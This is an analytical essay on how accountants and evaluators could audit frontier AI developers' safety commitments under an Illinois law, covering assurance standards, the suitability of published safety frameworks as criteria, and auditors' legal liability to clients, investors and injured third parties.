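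In an ordinary American examination, the developer also has to state in writing that it met the criteria. CPA Academy explains that a newer service, the direct examination, lets the accountant measure the subject without this statement. But according to the Journal of Accountancy, accountants can't use it for subjects that have their own section in the standards, and compliance has one. A developer in Illinois will therefore probably have to declare that it complied before an accountant can give an opinion. Making the declaration is useful in itself, because managers must decide what they think each promise means.

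Even when a rule is clear, an auditor may be unable to gather enough evidence to test compliance with it. Illinois bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but no auditor can collect everything that a company's staff said in a year. The auditor and the developer would have to agree on a list of sources to check, such as transparency reports, filings and official blog posts, and the report would have to disclose that list. The contract should also provide for interviews with staff, which the Illinois audit clause leaves out.

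If a condition isn't met and the client can't fix it, the practitioner must decline the assurance engagement. The IAASB makes an exception where the law requires the practitioner to accept, but the practitioner then can't state in the report that the engagement followed the standard. This exception wouldn't help much in Illinois, which requires developers to have an audit but doesn't require any particular firm to perform it.

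### What makes criteria suitable

The international standard lists five qualities that criteria must have, and AT-C 105 lists four.

| International quality | American equivalent | Meaning | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Relevance | The criteria lead to information that helps the report's users make decisions; the American wording asks that they be relevant to the subject matter | Judging safety tests by the length of the test reports |
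| Completeness | Completeness | The criteria omit nothing that could reasonably be expected to affect users' decisions | A release rule that ignores models used only by staff, when readers care about those too |
| Reliability | Measurability | Different practitioners would reach reasonably consistent results | "Robust safeguards", with no definition |
| Neutrality | Objectivity | The criteria are free from bias | A set of test questions that staff chose after seeing the scores |
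| Understandability | Not listed separately | Users can understand the resulting information | A score on an unexplained internal index |

Two of the differences are mostly differences in wording. Measurability doesn't require a number, since AT-C 105 accepts qualitative measurement if it is reasonably consistent. The international list's separate requirement of understandability matters more for frontier audits, because their readers include legislators and the public. An American accountant would still have to consider these readers, since criteria that mislead them would be hard to defend as relevant.

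Whether criteria are relevant and complete depends on who will use the report. ICAEW, the institute of chartered accountants in England and Wales, warns that criteria for reporting to a regulator may not suit a broader group. For example, an Illinois official may only want to know whether a developer broke the law, while a hospital choosing a model may want to know whether the model is safe.

### Three commitments put to the test

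The 2025 editions of three developers' frameworks contain very different kinds of commitments. Companies often revise these documents, so an auditor would have to use the wording in force on each date under audit.

**Google DeepMind's review before deployment.** The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework names capability levels at which a model could pose severe risks. If a model reaches one, the company releases it only after a corporate governance body has found the safety case adequate. (A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough.)

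This commitment passes if the question is whether the review took place. Two practitioners with the same minutes and release records should agree on whether the body decided before the release. They would first need definitions of the body and of "release", including whether a trial with 100 outside testers counts as one.

However, the duty applies only to models that reach a specified capability level, and the company decides whether they do. If its tests underestimate a model's capabilities, no review is required and the auditor finds no breach. To make the criteria more complete, the company could promise to record its capability finding and supporting tests for every model, and to have the governance body confirm each finding that a model is below the level. An auditor could then examine the models that were not reviewed as well as those that were.

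xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 permits deployment only if the system answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, such as dangerous requests about biology or chemistry. As written, this threshold isn't reliable enough for an auditor to use, because it doesn't specify how many queries to use, whether they include attempts to trick the model, or who decides whether a partial reply counts as an answer. A tester using 400 blunt requests and another using 400 disguised ones could get results on opposite sides of the threshold.

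Chance also matters. Suppose the system answers 15 of 400 queries, or 3.75 percent. If its true rate on queries of that kind were exactly 5 percent, it would still do this well or better about 15 percent of the time. A redrafted commitment could read:

> Before each release, staff will send the release version 400 requests, drawn at random from a set that an outside biosecurity group wrote and that nobody used in training. Two graders will apply the published marking guide. The company will release the system only if it answers 12 or fewer requests.

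A system with a true rate of 5 percent would pass that test less than 5 percent of the time. The practitioner would still need a specialist to judge whether the requests and the marking guide were fair, but different practitioners would now be checking the same thing.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before the company deploys a model with "High" capability. This requirement is not a reliable criterion for assurance, because competent experts could study the same evidence and disagree about what is sufficient. The guidance attached to ISAE 3000 also rules out vague descriptions of expectations as criteria. Other frameworks refer to reducing risk to an "acceptable" level, which calls for the same kind of judgment.

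OpenAI could redraft it in three ways, with different results:

- It could promise that its safety advisers will record a reasoned decision on a published list of questions. This passes, but it only lets the auditor confirm that a decision was made properly.
- It could promise that five outside specialists will each spend 100 hours trying to get a complete set of weapons instructions, and that it will release only if all five fail. This can pass, with a marking guide, but it measures resistance to one kind of attack.
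- It could promise that the chance of the model causing a mass-casualty event is below one in a million per year. This is precise and easy to understand, but it would fail on evidence, because nobody has a way to measure such a small probability for a new model.

So adding a number doesn't necessarily make a judgment auditable. The first two redrafts work because they replace the judgment with something an auditor can observe. Readers of the opinion need to know about that replacement.

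### Three questions and four kinds of engagement

People who ask for an audit often want to know whether the developer did what it said, whether its controls worked, and whether the remaining risk is acceptably low. An auditor should separate these questions before agreeing to the work, because a favourable answer to one doesn't imply a favourable answer to the others.

| Question | Suitable engagement | Sample conclusion |
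|---|---|---|
| Did the developer do what it said? | Reasonable assurance | "In our opinion, except for the late test of the third model, the developer kept the 14 listed commitments, in all material respects, during the year." |
| Did a control work throughout the year? | Reasonable assurance, if the control has a defined objective | "In our opinion, the control that blocks release without a recorded approval was suitably designed and operated effectively throughout the year." |
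| Does anything suggest that the developer's account of its monitoring is wrong? | Limited assurance, under the international standard | "Based on our procedures, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe the account is materially misstated." |
| How did the filters perform in one agreed test? | Agreed-upon procedures | "We sent the 400 requests in Appendix B to the release version. The filters stopped 388." |
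| Is the remaining risk acceptably low? | No assurance engagement, without agreed criteria | None. An evaluator or a panel of experts could publish a reasoned judgment. |

**Reasonable assurance** requires the practitioner to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, but not to zero. Under ISAE 3000, the practitioner must assess where the developer's statement could be materially wrong and examine the design of the relevant internal controls. Asking the people who run the controls is not enough. If the opinion relies on those controls, the practitioner must also test whether they worked.

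Under **limited assurance**, the practitioner accepts a higher risk of error, concentrates on areas where a material misstatement is likely to arise, and must investigate further only if something looks wrong. Neither level has a fixed sample size, but the difference between them can be large in practice. In the earlier example, where ten of 200 internal deployments skipped a required test, a practitioner who checked ten deployments at random would miss every failure about 59 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for a sample of 60.

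The current American review standard, AT-C 210, bars accountants from giving limited assurance on internal control or on compliance with laws. Agreed-upon procedures alone wouldn't satisfy the Illinois law, because it requires a conclusion on compliance and a practitioner performing those procedures doesn't give one. An American accountant who does the Illinois audit under these standards will therefore have to offer reasonable assurance, which requires more work than limited assurance.

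Agreed-upon procedures are more useful for technical results because the accountant doesn't have to decide whether 388 out of 400 is good enough. An evaluator can comment on the figure separately. The danger is that a press release will describe the exercise as an audit that the filters passed.

A developer also can't easily switch to a weaker service after an unfavorable finding. Suppose the practitioner finds the late test and the developer asks to change the engagement to agreed-upon procedures on the other two models. Under the IAASB's rules, the practitioner must refuse unless there is a reasonable justification for the change, and avoiding an embarrassing opinion would not be one. The practitioner also can't disregard evidence already obtained.

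The practitioner also has to decide how serious a breach must be to count as material. Financial auditors often start with a percentage of profit or revenue, which is useless here. A missing signature on one test record might be immaterial, but releasing a model six days before its weapons test is probably material, even if the test result is reassuring. The practitioner should agree with the specialists on how to treat cases like these before looking at the records.

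### AVERI's assurance levels

AVERI, the institute that promotes independent audits, has proposed a different scale with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe the levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* and call their own cost estimates very uncertain.

| Level | Length and access | What the auditor could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks to a few months; testing several versions of a model from outside, plus some internal information | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
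| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to the workings of key systems, decision records, interviews across the company | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | About $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models and authority to examine anything | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
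| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | Evasion techniques that nobody has yet thought of | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible. The earlier central estimate of $1.6 million for an Illinois audit would fall within the cost range of AAL-2, which includes repeating a sample of the developer's tests and checking how staff made release decisions.

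Accountants' assurance levels describe how confident the practitioner is in one conclusion, whatever its scope. AALs combine confidence with how much of the company the auditor examined and how far the auditor trusted it. An accountant could give reasonable assurance that a committee met before each of three releases without examining a model. On AVERI's scale, that would be a narrow finding that reveals little about the company's overall risk.

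Using the label "limited assurance" for both AAL-1 and accountants' engagements is likely to cause confusion. Brundage and colleagues give a sample AAL-1 conclusion that a three-week evaluation found no evidence that a system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. It is worded negatively, like an accountant's limited assurance conclusion, but an accountant would first need criteria for "reliably" and "novel". Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that an AAL-1 engagement wouldn't count as an audit under some other fields' standards.

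The two scales also differ in how long findings remain valid. An accountant's opinion usually covers a past period and stays true of that period. Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, for example after a major change to the model. This suits AI systems better, but somebody must watch for such changes.

A report could give both ratings, such as "reasonable assurance on the 14 listed commitments, with AAL-2 access", so that readers know how sure the auditor was and how much the auditor could see.

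### Can a law or the developer's framework supply the criteria?

A law can supply criteria, and the guidance to ISAE 3000 presumes that these are suitable unless something indicates otherwise. Some of Illinois's duties, such as the 30-day deadline for publishing a changed framework, work well as criteria on their own. The duty to describe an approach to ten topics is a weaker criterion, because one vague paragraph per topic might satisfy it. The most important duty is to comply with the framework, and the developer writes those criteria itself.

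Accounting standards allow a company to write criteria for its own purposes, but the practitioner cannot presume that those criteria are suitable. A developer could choose promises it is almost certain to keep, or relax a threshold a week before a release and then comply with the new version. The opinion should therefore identify each version of the framework and its dates, and the practitioner should look closely at any change made shortly before a release. Brundage and colleagues go further and want auditors to be able to set their own metrics and criteria.

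The report's readers must have access to the criteria, so if the developer redacts a security threshold, the public can't tell what "complied" means. In such cases, American accountants normally restrict the report to readers who have the full criteria, but Illinois requires the developer to publish its audit report.

A real framework will contain both clear and vague commitments. Suppose one has 40 commitments, of which 25 are suitable as written, ten need definitions and five depend on undefined judgments. Before the audit year begins, the developer could publish a schedule explaining how it will measure the 35 that are suitable or can be made so. The auditor could give an opinion on those and list the other five as outside the opinion's scope.

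It is doubtful that this would satisfy Illinois, because the audit has to cover compliance with the whole section. Under the IAASB's rules, an accountant who accepted the job and then found some criteria unsuitable would have to consider withdrawing. An accountant who continued would have to give a qualified or adverse opinion, or decline to give one. A qualified opinion might embarrass a developer whose only fault was vague writing, but it would show the public which promises nobody can check. New York's pending bill would require verifiers to disclose the same information.

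Illinois limits the audit to a task that auditors can realistically perform, checking compliance, since a firm can defend a finding about dates and records more easily than one about acceptable danger. But a developer with strict promises can fail while one with weak promises passes. The law also gives developers a reason to make their next frameworks vaguer, since an auditor can't easily prove a breach of an undefined commitment.

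If an accounting firm declines an audit because the criteria are unsuitable, the developer might still find an auditor that doesn't apply that suitability test. An evaluator or certifier may use ISAE 3000 if it follows equally demanding ethical and quality rules, but Illinois doesn't clearly require it to use that standard. The law would work better if it required every auditor to identify commitments too vague to assess.

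### New criteria in 2025 and 2026

The AICPA is revising the Trust Services Criteria, which accountants use in SOC 2 reports to examine a service company's controls over matters such as security and confidentiality. The public can comment on the draft until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*). In November the AICPA also proposed changes to the criteria for describing the company's system (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). KPMG expects the revised Trust Services Criteria to cover emerging technologies such as AI, according to the notice for its webcast *The future of SOC reporting*.

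Security criteria of this kind could help an auditor judge who can copy an unreleased model, but they wouldn't help much in judging whether a weapons test was demanding enough. That needs criteria from people who design such tests.

In October 2026, the AICPA joined the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that certifies and insures AI agents, to offer an assurance certification. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. Business risk differs from catastrophic risk, and a certificate suitable for a company's customer service agent may not be suitable for the developer that trained the underlying model.

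AIUC's existing standard, AIUC-1, includes technical testing. Schellman (2026), its first authorised auditor, describes thousands of adversarial scenarios and quarterly tests of how agents behave. But Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what to certify. He also objects that AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. AIUC's founders reply that careless certification would cost them money in insurance claims. That gives AIUC a reason to care about insured losses, but not necessarily about harms that its policies exclude.

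The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published an AI Risk Management Framework and, more recently, a draft profile on cybersecurity and AI. Zeltser classifies both as guidance on managing risk and notes that the framework offers no direct route to certification. A developer could adopt parts of either as criteria but would have to add its own thresholds and definitions.

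In February and March 2026, the AICPA's Auditing Standards Board proposed revisions to its rules for practitioners, including AT-C 105 and 205. According to the Journal of Accountancy, the revisions will apply to engagements that begin on or after 15 June 2029 if the board adopts them. The first Illinois audits will therefore normally use the current text. The proposals would add special sections for sustainability information but none for AI. The IAASB's standards likewise cover how to judge criteria, but others decide what the criteria contain.

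### Do auditable criteria reward paperwork?

Critics of this approach can point out that a developer will improve whatever the auditor checks. If the criterion is a signed review before release, the developer can supply every signature even if its committee spends only ten minutes on each model. Another developer whose engineers argue for weeks about a dangerous result, but keep poor minutes, may get a worse opinion. Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance* covers a report that urges accountants to help write the criteria. This may make the problem worse, because accountants may favour things they already know how to check.

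Some people who don't oppose auditing share this worry. Brundage and colleagues warn frontier audits could devolve into "a checkbox exercise", and Zeltser says auditors' promises of "fast and easy" work have threatened the credibility of SOC reports.

Records still have some value. In the running example, the late weapons test is discovered only because the company dated its files, and a manager who must sign a reasoned decision is easier to hold responsible. Better criteria can also make empty paperwork harder to produce. A framework could require the committee to see any outside evaluator's results, explain any disagreement in writing, and let the auditor repeat a random sample of the tests. The committee could still meet the first two requirements in a ten-minute meeting, but repeating the tests would show whether the sampled results can be reproduced.

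This reply works for sloppy or superficial controls. It is less convincing for dangers that nobody knows how to test, because a developer could satisfy every criterion and still be wrong about its model. More criteria would mostly produce more records. For those dangers, a developer could publish an evaluator's signed judgment alongside the assurance opinion, including any disagreement among the experts, so that readers can distinguish the judgment about danger from the checking of records.

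## Working out who can sue: the client and those who relied on the report

An auditor can accept an engagement properly and still give a wrong opinion. Whether people who lose money as a result can recover it from the auditor depends heavily on their relationship with the auditor, no matter how careless the audit was.

Suppose an auditor reports that a developer's control for blocking releases without a recorded approval worked throughout 2028, and the developer publishes a summary. But a software change had broken the control that March. In 2029 the developer finds that it released its main model without the required tests and withdraws it. An investment fund that paid $20 million for shares in the developer now holds shares worth $12 million. A logistics company that had built its booking system on the model spends $900,000 on a replacement. Both had read the summary. Nobody was physically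 hurt, and courts treat injuries differently from financial losses.

To win a negligence claim, the fund would have to prove four things:

- The auditor owed the fund a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable care towards it.
- The auditor breached that duty by doing less than a reasonably skilled auditor would have done.
- The breach caused the loss. The fund would have to show that it would have stayed out, or paid less, if the report had disclosed the broken control.
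- The fund suffered a loss that the law recognises. If a rival's new model accounts for $3 million of the fall in the shares, the fund can claim at most $5 million.

### The developer's own claim

The developer has the simplest claim because it hired the auditor. A contract for professional work normally requires reasonable care, even if no written term requires it, and the developer can sue if the auditor failed to take that care.

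The contract usually also limits what the developer can recover. Common terms cap damages at the fee or a multiple of it, exclude lost profits and shorten the time for suing. With a cap equal to a $1.6 million fee, a developer that lost $30 million could recover at most $1.6 million. Courts generally won't apply a cap to fraud, and New York's won't apply one to gross negligence either.

The auditor could also argue that the developer caused most of its own loss, because the developer's staff broke the control and its managers probably signed a statement that it worked. If senior managers knew about the fault and hid it, a New York court might treat their fraud as the company's and reject the claim entirely, as the state's highest court did in *Kirschner v. KPMG* (2010). A bankruptcy trustee who takes over a failed developer's claims can face the same defence.

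### Why outsiders rarely get past the first element

The fund and the logistics company never agreed to the cap, so it wouldn't normally limit their claims. But they would have difficulty showing that the auditor owed them a duty.

**New York** set the pattern in *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), which the California Supreme Court's *Bily v. Arthur Young & Co* (1992) recounts in detail. Auditors approved a balance sheet showing that a company was worth $1 million when it was insolvent. They knew the company would show their opinion to outsiders and supplied 32 numbered copies. A lender they had never heard of relied on one and lent the company $165,000. The court let the lender pursue a fraud claim but rejected its negligence claim. It reasoned that allowing negligence claims like this could expose accountants, for one careless slip, to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate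 time to an indeterminate class".

*Credit Alliance v. Arthur Andersen* (1985) turned this into a three-part test. The accountant must have known that the report would serve a particular purpose, known that a known party was meant to rely on it for that purpose, and done something that links the accountant to that party and shows an understanding of that reliance. The court allowed a claim by a lender that had dealt directly and often with its borrower's auditor, and dismissed one by a lender that had no such contact.

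Many other states follow section 552 of the **Restatement (Second) of Torts**, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute. Section 552 doesn't require linking conduct. An auditor can be liable to a limited group of people if it intends to guide them, or knows its client intends to, in a particular transaction or one much like it. If a client says the audit will support a $50,000 loan, the auditor may be liable to whichever bank makes the loan. But an auditor who prepares a yearly report for no stated purpose isn't liable to a bank that happens to rely on it. The rule requires notice because an auditor who knows about a deal can charge more for the risk or turn down the work.

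California adopted section 552 in *Bily*. Arthur Young had approved accounts showing that Osborne Computer made a $69,000 profit in 1982. The investors' expert said the company had actually lost more than $3 million. Osborne went bankrupt in 1983, and a jury awarded investors about $4.3 million for professional negligence.

The California Supreme Court reversed the award. It held that only the client can sue for negligence in how the auditor did the work. Outsiders can sue for negligent misrepresentation, meaning a false statement made without reasonable grounds, but only if they belong to the group described in section 552. The court gave three reasons. First, the client controls the accounts and the auditor only checks them, so liability to every foreseeable reader would be out of proportion to the auditor's fault. Second, investors and lenders can protect themselves by contract, for example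 by paying for their own investigation. Third, wider liability would probably make audits scarcer and more expensive without improving them.

In **Illinois**, *225 ILCS 450/30.1* bars anyone but the client from suing an accountant over professional services, except for fraud or intentional misrepresentation, or where the accountant knew that a "primary intent" of the client was to benefit or influence the particular person suing. An accountant can limit the second exception to specific readers by listing them in writing and sending them a copy. The law firm Williams Montgomery & John credits the Illinois CPA Society with helping to get the law passed in 1986. Polelle criticised it early on, in *Accountants' Privity Shield*, for reviving a defence that let accountants escape liability to anyone outside the contract.

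The statute protects accountants less in court than it appears to. In *Freeman, Freeman & Salzman, P.C. v. Lipper*, investors sued PwC over its work for a group of funds. A trial judge dismissed the claims, ruling that PwC owed the investors no duty, but the appeal court revived them. Presiding Justice Hoffman and a colleague wrote that the statute is a defence for the accountant to raise, so investors don't have to allege the client's "primary intent" at the start. That makes it harder for an accountant to end a case early.

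The statute protects only those "licensed or authorized to practice under this Act", which excludes auditors who are not accountants, such as a typical model evaluator or certification body. An accounting firm that audits a developer's safety controls is probably covered because the protection refers broadly to "professional services", although the Illinois General Assembly's *Illinois Compiled Statutes* describe the act's purpose in terms of financial statements. An accounting firm and a model evaluator could therefore make the same mistake in the same kind of audit and face different liability rules.

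An evaluator would have to rely on judge-made law. Illinois courts generally reject negligence claims for purely financial loss, with an exception for businesses that supply information to guide others in their dealings. Before the statute, they also asked whether the client had hired the accountant to benefit or influence the outsider. A court might ask the same about an evaluator, but the evaluator couldn't count on a letter to fix the list of possible claimants. Accountants may also lose that advantage, since the section lapses on 1 January 2029 unless legislators renew it.

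Courts in **England** reach a similar result by asking what the audit was for. In *Caparo Industries v Dickman* (1990), a company bought shares in an electronics firm, took it over, and then sued the auditors, claiming that the audited accounts had overstated the firm's profits. The House of Lords held that a duty of care requires foreseeable harm and a sufficiently close relationship, and that imposing the duty must be fair, just and reasonable. The buyer lost because the law requires company audits so that shareholders as a body can supervise the directors, not to help individuals choose investments. An English court would probably ask the same question about a compulsory AI audit, and an investor would struggle to recover losses if the audit's purpose was public safety.

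### The fund and the logistics company

The fund's chances depend on what the auditor knew about the share sale. The table shows whether the auditor would probably owe the fund a duty of care. The fund would still have to prove the other three elements.

| What the auditor knew and did | New York | California | Illinois, accounting firm | Illinois, evaluator or certifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared a yearly report, which the developer published | No | No | No | Probably not |
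| Knew the report would support a $500 million share sale to a few investors, but had no contact with the fund | Probably not | Probably | Doubtful | Unsettled |
| Knew the developer wanted the report to persuade the fund, and presented it to the fund | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |

The states differ most clearly in the middle row. California doesn't require the auditor to know the fund's name if the auditor knows about the sale. New York requires contact between the auditor and the fund as well as knowledge of the sale. The Illinois statute refers to the "particular person" who sues, so the fund would have to show that the auditor knew the developer meant to influence that fund specifically.

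The logistics company is probably in the top row everywhere. Its best chance is in California, if the developer had told the auditor that it would send the summary to companies considering a contract. But the California Supreme Court requires a transaction specific enough for the auditor to assess its risk. Five named customers with contracts of known value might meet that test, but thousands of unknown customers almost certainly wouldn't.

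Even a fund in the bottom row could fail to prove causation. In *Bily* the court doubted that investors eager to buy into a fast-growing computer company would have decided against it if the auditor had reported a $3 million loss. An auditor could make the same argument about a fund that wanted shares in a leading AI developer before it went public.

A legal duty to publish complicates the top row. Under a separate rule in Section 552, people with a public duty to supply information can be liable to anyone the duty is meant to protect, in the kinds of transactions it covers. In a partly comparable insurance dispute, the one behind *Arthur Andersen v. Superior Court* (1998), a California trial court refused to dismiss a claim that the state's insurance commissioner had brought against an auditor. But Illinois places the duty to have an audit and publish it on the developer, and the aim is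 to reduce catastrophic risk. The fund would therefore have a hard time arguing that legislators meant to protect its share purchase.

Evaluators who publish for everyone are fairly safe from lawsuits by readers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that METR, which now has access similar to an employee's, will publish the results of its risk assessments. An investor who relied on those results would normally be in the same position as any other reader. METR could also argue that section 552 doesn't cover unpaid work, because it applies to information supplied in the course of a business or profession, or where the supplier has a financial interest.

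### If a share prospectus cites the report

Different liability rules apply when a developer sells shares to the public. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 covers the registration statement, which a company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and which includes the prospectus. Liability under Section 11 extends to accountants, engineers, appraisers and anyone else whose profession gives authority to their statements, if they consented to being named as having prepared or certified part of the registration statement or a report used with it.

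Under section 11, if an expert's statement was materially false, the expert has to show that it investigated reasonably and had reasonable grounds to believe the statement. The buyer doesn't have to prove that the expert was careless, and usually doesn't need to have read the report or dealt with the expert. Damages can't exceed the price at which the company offered the shares, so the expert knows the maximum before it consents.

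The fund in the example bought its shares privately, so it couldn't sue under section 11. But if the developer later quoted the same report in a public offering, with the auditor's consent, a stranger who bought ten shares could sue. The developer must file that consent when it quotes or summarises a report and attributes it to an expert. It can usually avoid this requirement by presenting the conclusion as management's own and saying only that managers considered outside work.

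Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October for a Nasdaq listing, is an obvious place to look for an outside safety assessor. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) reports that the company commits to embedded evaluators. This commitment doesn't make the evaluators liable under section 11, because a company can promise to use evaluators without naming them as experts. Mowshowitz's ten main points don't mention any evaluator consenting to be named as an expert, but this is weak evidence because a short list could easily omit it. The public record described here therefore doesn't establish whether any developer's filing names a safety assessor as an expert. An investor can check by reading the filing's "Experts" section and the consents filed as exhibits.

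### When the rating agencies refused

Experts can also refuse to be named, and in 2010 the credit-rating agencies did so together. SEC Rule 436(g) had let companies quote credit ratings in registration statements without the agencies counting as experts. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress repealed the rule in the Dodd-Frank Act, effective 22 July 2010. Companies then generally needed the agencies' consent to quote their ratings, and giving it would expose the agencies to liability under section 11.

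Standard & Poor's, Moody's, Fitch and DBRS withdrew their ratings from public offering documents, according to American Banker's *Ford Pushes Through with Offering Despite Problems in ABS Market*. Many companies could leave ratings out, but sellers of asset-backed securities, which are bonds repaid from pools of loans, had to disclose any rating on which the sale depended. The law firm Sheppard Mullin called this a "catch-22". Ford's finance company had to halt a $1.08 billion sale of bonds backed by car loans.

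Within a day, the SEC's staff told Ford that they wouldn't recommend enforcement against sellers of these securities who omitted the ratings, and the sale went ahead. The relief was due to end in January 2011, but the SEC's *Ford Motor Credit Company LLC* (2010), a staff letter dated 23 November, extended it "pending further notice". The agencies were still refusing, and the staff understood that registered offerings would stop without the extension.

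The Massachusetts Attorney General objected that a promise not to enforce a rule doesn't settle whether someone is breaking it. More than a decade later, the relief was still in place. Americans for Financial Reform's *Letters to Regulators* (2022) asked the SEC to withdraw it, arguing that it defeated the clear intent of Congress and left the agencies among the few participants in the financial system exempt from section 11.

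The agencies prevailed because the market couldn't operate without them. An AI auditor who refused consent today would have less power, because no comparable rule requires a developer to include a safety audit in its prospectus. The developer would leave the report out and sell its shares anyway. If Congress required such reports in prospectuses, the few qualified auditors could halt offerings as the agencies did, and the SEC would face the same choice.

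### Proving carelessness without a standard

A claimant who establishes a duty still has to prove that the auditor was careless. In *Bily*, the investors' expert measured the audit against the profession's auditing standards and listed more than 40 deficiencies. The judge told the jury to compare Arthur Young with reputable certified public accountants in the same community. Although a commonly used guide to the auditing standards ran to more than 1,000 pages, the California Supreme Court thought few audits would survive criticism in hindsight.

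Neither side would have such a guide in a dispute over a frontier audit. In the earlier example of the skipped tests, an auditor who checked only ten of the 200 deployments would probably have missed every failure. The fund's expert could call that careless and say the auditor should have checked at least 60. The auditor's expert could reply that nobody had set a minimum and that other auditors also checked ten. A jury would have little basis for choosing between them.

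Lawyers would look for substitutes. The contract might specify the sample, and an accountant who claimed to follow the attestation standards would have to meet them. Lawyers could also use the operating procedures that auditors file with California's registry. An auditor who promised in that filing to check 60 deployments but checked only ten would struggle to defend the audit. Unfortunately, this risk gives auditors a reason to file vague procedures.

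The lack of a standard can also hurt the auditor, because it can't defend itself by showing that it followed accepted rules. Courts can even find a whole industry's habits careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for having no working radios to receive storm warnings, even though few owners then supplied them. A court could similarly decide that any competent auditor would have tried to release a model without approval to see whether the control stopped it.

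### Would wider liability make auditors more careful?

New Jersey's supreme court gave the best-known argument for wider liability in *Rosenblum v. Adler* (1983). The court let people sue if the auditor should have foreseen that the company would give them its accounts for a proper business purpose. It expected auditors to respond by reviewing more thoroughly and supervising more closely, and the audited companies to bear much of the cost. Wisconsin's supreme court added that lenders who couldn't recover their losses from auditors would have to absorb bad loans or pay for their own checks, which would make credit more expensive.

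This argument is stronger for frontier audits because, as several evaluators and critics have warned, the developer chooses the auditor and may prefer a lenient one. If readers of the report could sue, the auditor would have a financial reason to be strict even when that displeased its client.

The California Supreme Court answered that nobody had produced data showing that liability improves audits. It expected auditors to avoid young industries, where businesses often fail and the auditor may be the only solvent party left to sue. It also cited the legal economist Daniel Fischel, who pointed out that liability deters carelessness only if careful auditors are less likely than careless ones to be sued successfully. Without settled standards, an AI auditor can't be confident that being careful will reduce that risk.

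The possible claims are also very large. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reported that Anthropic's value was expected to top $1 trillion. A 1 percent fall in the shares of a company worth $1 trillion costs its investors $10 billion, about 140 times the $71 million in commitments that METR raised in 2026. A small evaluator that faced claims for even a fraction of that loss would stop publishing or close.

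On the evidence so far, unlimited liability, at least, seems more likely to drive auditors away than to make them more careful. But the court's point that readers can protect themselves applies much better to the fund than to the logistics company. A fund investing $20 million can insist on a report addressed to it, but a small customer can't make a developer open its records and has no say in what the auditor checks. In her dissent in *Bily v. Arthur Young & Co*, Justice Joyce Kennard called the majority's rules arbitrary, and that criticism seems right for customers like the logistics company.

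A legislature could give such customers a limited claim. For example, it could let anyone who relied on a compulsory published audit sue for negligence, with total damages for each report capped at ten times the fee. On a $1.6 million audit, claimants could together recover at most $16 million. The logistics company might get back its $900,000 if few others claimed, and an auditor would know its maximum liability before it signed. The cap would have to cover investors too, because their claims could otherwise ruin the auditor, but investors might then take most of the $16 million.

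## Working out who can sue: people injured after a clean report

The investment fund and the logistics company lost money because they trusted an audit report. A patient who dies after an AI system attacks a hospital had probably never heard of the audit, so rules about who may rely on a report don't fit the case. Some of the courts' reasons for protecting auditors don't apply either. A fund can pay for its own investigation before it buys shares, but a patient can't negotiate with an AI developer's auditor. Courts have also long been more willing to compensate injuries than purely financial losses.

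The injured person still has to show that the auditor owed a duty of care to strangers.

### How an inspector can owe a duty to strangers

The main American rule is section 324A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts. It covers anyone who undertakes a service for someone else, paid or unpaid, and should recognise that the service is necessary to protect third persons. If that person's carelessness leads to physical harm, a third person can recover when at least one of these is true:

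- The carelessness increased the risk of harm.
- The person had taken over a duty that the client owed to the third person.
- The harm occurred because the client or the third person relied on the service.

If a lift inspector overlooks a worn cable, many courts would say that the inspector didn't increase the risk, because the cable was just as worn before the visit. The second condition might apply if the building's owner had handed over all responsibility for checking the lift. The third might apply if the owner cancelled its own check because the inspector was coming. An injured passenger can base a claim on the owner's reliance even if the passenger never knew about the inspector.

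In *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher* (1967), a man injured by an exploding extinguisher sued Underwriters Laboratories, which had tested and approved the design. A federal court in Delaware applied section 324A and refused to dismiss the claim before trial.

The California Supreme Court was stricter in *Artiglio v. Corning* (1998). Women with silicone breast implants sued Dow Chemical, which had researched the safety of silicone for the implants' manufacturer, Dow Corning. They lost because Dow Chemical had not undertaken a service that it should have recognised as necessary for their protection. An evaluator that publishes general research on AI hacking could make a similar argument, but one that a developer hired to check whether a particular model was safe to release would find it much harder to do so.

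A related rule, section 311, deals with false information that puts people in danger. The California Supreme Court applied it in *Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School District* (1997). A student said that a school administrator had molested her, and that his former employers had recommended him warmly despite knowing of earlier complaints. She had never seen their letters, but the court let her claim proceed because her school had relied on them when it hired him. Someone injured after a clean audit would be in a similar position, although an auditor who overlooks a fault is less blameworthy than a former employer who conceals complaints.

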